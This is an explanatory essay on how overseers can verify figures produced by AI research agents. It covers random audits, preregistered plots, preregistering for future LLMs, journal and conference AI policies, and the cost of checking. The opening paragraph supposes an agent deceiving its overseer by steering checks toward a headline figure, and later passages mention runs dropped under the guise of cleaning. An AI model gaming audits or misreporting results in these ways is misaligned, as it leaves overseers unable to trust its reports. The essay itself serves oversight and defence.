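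Even with a good ranking, some checks should stay random. The fault rate among figures that looked suspicious is a poor estimate of the rate among all figures, and targeted checks tend to miss kinds of fault that nobody expected. If the overseer always checks the headline figure, the people running the agent may put all their effort into that figure. An agent trying to deceive its overseer would have the same incentive. The overseer can avoid this by choosing the figures for random checks after the agent has handed in its files.

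The evidence for random audits of research comes mostly from theory. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated 100 competing laboratories in which careless work produced more papers and new laboratories copied successful ones. Without audits, quality collapsed in nearly every simulation. Auditing about 2% of papers prevented the collapse in 95% of simulations, at an estimated cost of $169 per published paper.

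Most of the benefit came from assuming that audited laboratories, and others connected with them, would take more care afterwards. That assumption could hold for a company that runs research agents. It is less likely to hold for the agent itself, because a new copy retains nothing from the last audit unless someone changes its instructions or training.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing the people instead. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research, partly at random and partly by risk, and question the staff responsible for it without letting them rely on AI to answer. The staff would get too little notice to cram. If they didn't understand the work well enough, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. No AI company has yet piloted the idea.

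### Deciding on the plot before seeing the results

An overseer can also reduce the checking needed by leaving the agent fewer choices. One way is preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis, measurements, exclusions and analysis in a timestamped plan before collecting the data. A reader can then compare the published result with the plan and see what changed.

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers have any results. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan properly. This removes much of the reward for finding a significant result.

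Both practices are associated with far fewer positive findings. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the US trial registry opened, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later did. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers.

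Neither comparison was a randomized experiment. Medicine changed in other ways after 2000, and psychologists may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas or for replications. But differences this large are hard to explain without some reduction in selective reporting.

A plan does little good if nobody compares it with the results. Barnett and colleagues cite a project that checked 67 recent trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 reported different outcomes from the ones in their plans.

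For a research agent, the plan can specify the plot itself. In the image-classifier example, it might look like this:

| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Metric | Accuracy on the 10,000 test images at the end of training |
| Runs | 20 per method, with seeds 0 to 19 |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash. The agent repeats them with the same seed and lists them in the caption |
| Axes | Accuracy from one point below the lowest run to one point above the highest, with every run as a dot |
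| Error bars | 95% confidence interval for each method's average across seeds |

The number of runs should depend on the smallest gain worth detecting. As calculated earlier, 20 runs per method could easily miss a gain of half a point. The agent can write the plotting script in advance and test it on made-up numbers. If the harness stores the plan and script where the agent can't edit them, the overseer can confirm that the agent used the same script on the real results. The harness log should also show that no training runs took place before the agent filed the plan.

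The agent should still be free to explore. If it notices that the new method does unusually well on pictures of ships, it can plot that result and label it "exploratory: chosen after seeing the results". The overseer can treat the plot as a reason to run a new test with fresh seeds. Preregistration won't fix a bad metric or an unfair baseline, but someone who reads the plan may notice them before the agent runs any experiments.

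### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. That condition is hard to meet when the data come from a language model, for instance when researchers ask one to label thousands of documents. A researcher can try a dozen prompts in an afternoon, find one that gives the desired answer, and preregister it. Running that prompt again on the same model may reproduce the answer.

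In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers settle their prompts and analysis on current models, then preregister them along with a rule defining which future models are eligible. The confirmatory analysis uses the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody can have tuned the prompts to that model's answers, because it wasn't available when they were preregistered.

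The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the researchers presumed that none were. In the other, models compared food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if a model labeled at least 3% of reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

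The next model failed to reproduce the false result in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The researchers also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026, and six of seven hacks failed on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks that a deliberately biased prompt stops working on the next model, because the 53% threshold is easy to reach by chance. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time, so a second model that also guessed would miss it about 69% of the time. That is close to the 73% of diary hacks that failed on the next model. Only two of the diary results reached 59%, the level a one-sided significance test would require. Many of the "hacks" may therefore have been chance results that did not repeat on the next model, though the protocol would still have protected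 readers from them.

Roughly a quarter of the false results also survived, and the tests covered only two tasks, each with two possible answers. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days for the models in the study. A researcher could secretly preregister several plans and report only the one that worked, though registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or making plans public after a delay. The method helps only when a language model produces or labels the data, so it wouldn't help with the image-classifier plot, where new seeds serve the same purpose.

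### What journals and conferences require

Current rules hold human authors responsible for what an agent produces, but differ on how much the authors must disclose about a plot.

Elsevier has the most specific rule. Its *Generative AI policies for journals* allow authors to use AI for plots only if the plots derive directly from the underlying data, by reproducible methods that the paper reports. Authors must name the tool, its version and its developer, and editors may ask for documentation of its use.

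Springer Nature requires authors to declare their use of AI, and prohibits fabricated results and AI use that produces unverifiable output. However, its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* exempts tables and "simple graphs" from its restrictions on AI-generated images. An August summary of the rules, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), puts data cleaning in the lowest-risk category. That seems too relaxed for research agents, since dropping a few low-scoring runs can look like cleaning and still change the result.

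The machine-learning conference ICLR requires authors to disclose when AI cleaned their data, designed experiments or interpreted results, but its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* only recommends disclosure when AI created or modified a figure. If a language model produces a substantial falsehood, ICLR treats it as an ethics violation by the authors and can reject the paper without review.

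NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, warns that vague instructions to an AI system can produce hallucinated plots. Its main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) makes authors responsible for every figure and does not allow agents to be authors. It encourages but does not require authors to submit code. For position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS requires the text to be substantially human-written.

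None of these rules requires authors to submit a run log with every paper, so an editor who suspects selective reporting usually has to ask for one. Ding and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that includes seeds, execution traces and how the authors selected their results. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) recommends that funding plans include, alongside computing and staff, a verification budget to pay for replication, independent code review and experts to read figures and their source data.

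### What AI laboratories say about their own checks

AI companies have published more about how much research their agents do than about how the companies verify it. People at OpenAI still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy systems, according to a company statement reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This arrangement makes people responsible for the results, but the statement doesn't specify what they have to check before accepting a figure.

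Bodkin and colleagues examined the measures of research automation that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. One of these measures is how often staff intervene in an agent's work, but a person may intervene because they understood the code or just because the output looked wrong. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is one person's account and doesn't establish OpenAI's procedures.

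Meta has been more specific about the agent that helps its staff with A/B tests. The system rejects a formal report unless every figure links to the output of an approved procedure, and the company audits completed sessions for p-hacking. But these tests follow a standard design, so they are much easier to police than open-ended research.

Outside checks may become more common. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could trace a sample of internal figures back to the runs that produced them, but the commitments do not include testing whether staff understand the work.

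### Does checking cancel the time saved?

The main objection to all this checking is that it uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes evaluators who spent hours going through code and logs to find out what The AI Scientist had actually optimized in one experiment. This took nearly as much effort as the original research.

Reviewers may already be stretched. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed proposed code changes in more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with detectable AI use and by 54% for other changes. This is consistent with people having more to review and no extra time, but cleaner code could also explain it, and the study did not cover research figures.

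An agent saves time if directing it and checking its work take less time than doing the work by hand. Suppose an experiment would take a person 40 hours, and directing an agent to do it takes two. The person would still save time if checking took less than 38 hours. Most checks on a single figure take far less than that if the agent has kept its files in order. Human work also needs checking, so the comparison should include only the extra checking time that the agent's work requires.

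People may also check more when checking is easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which participants engaged more with an AI system's output when verifying it took less effort. Linking each plotted point to its run may therefore help more than telling people to be careful.

The best reply to the objection is that agents can be easier to audit than people, because a harness can log their work and an overseer can replay it. In mathematics, an agent can write its proof in a language that a program checks step by step. No such check exists for an experimental figure, because a program can confirm that the numbers match the files but not that the experiment was a good test of the claim.

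The size of this advantage depends on the system. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compares Xcientist, a system designed to keep its claims linked to evidence, with other research agents. With the same fixed budget for each audit, the auditor was unable to check 7.2% of the links in Xcientist's work, compared with 42% to 59% for the other systems. These percentages are approximate, since human reviewers changed 6 of the 20 automated verdicts they examined. They also measure only whether the auditor could check a link, and a link that can be checked may still be wrong.

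An overseer choosing between agents can run a small version of this test by asking each one for a figure and timing how long it takes to trace one point back to the run that produced it. If that takes all afternoon, checking the agent's work will probably use more time than the agent saves.
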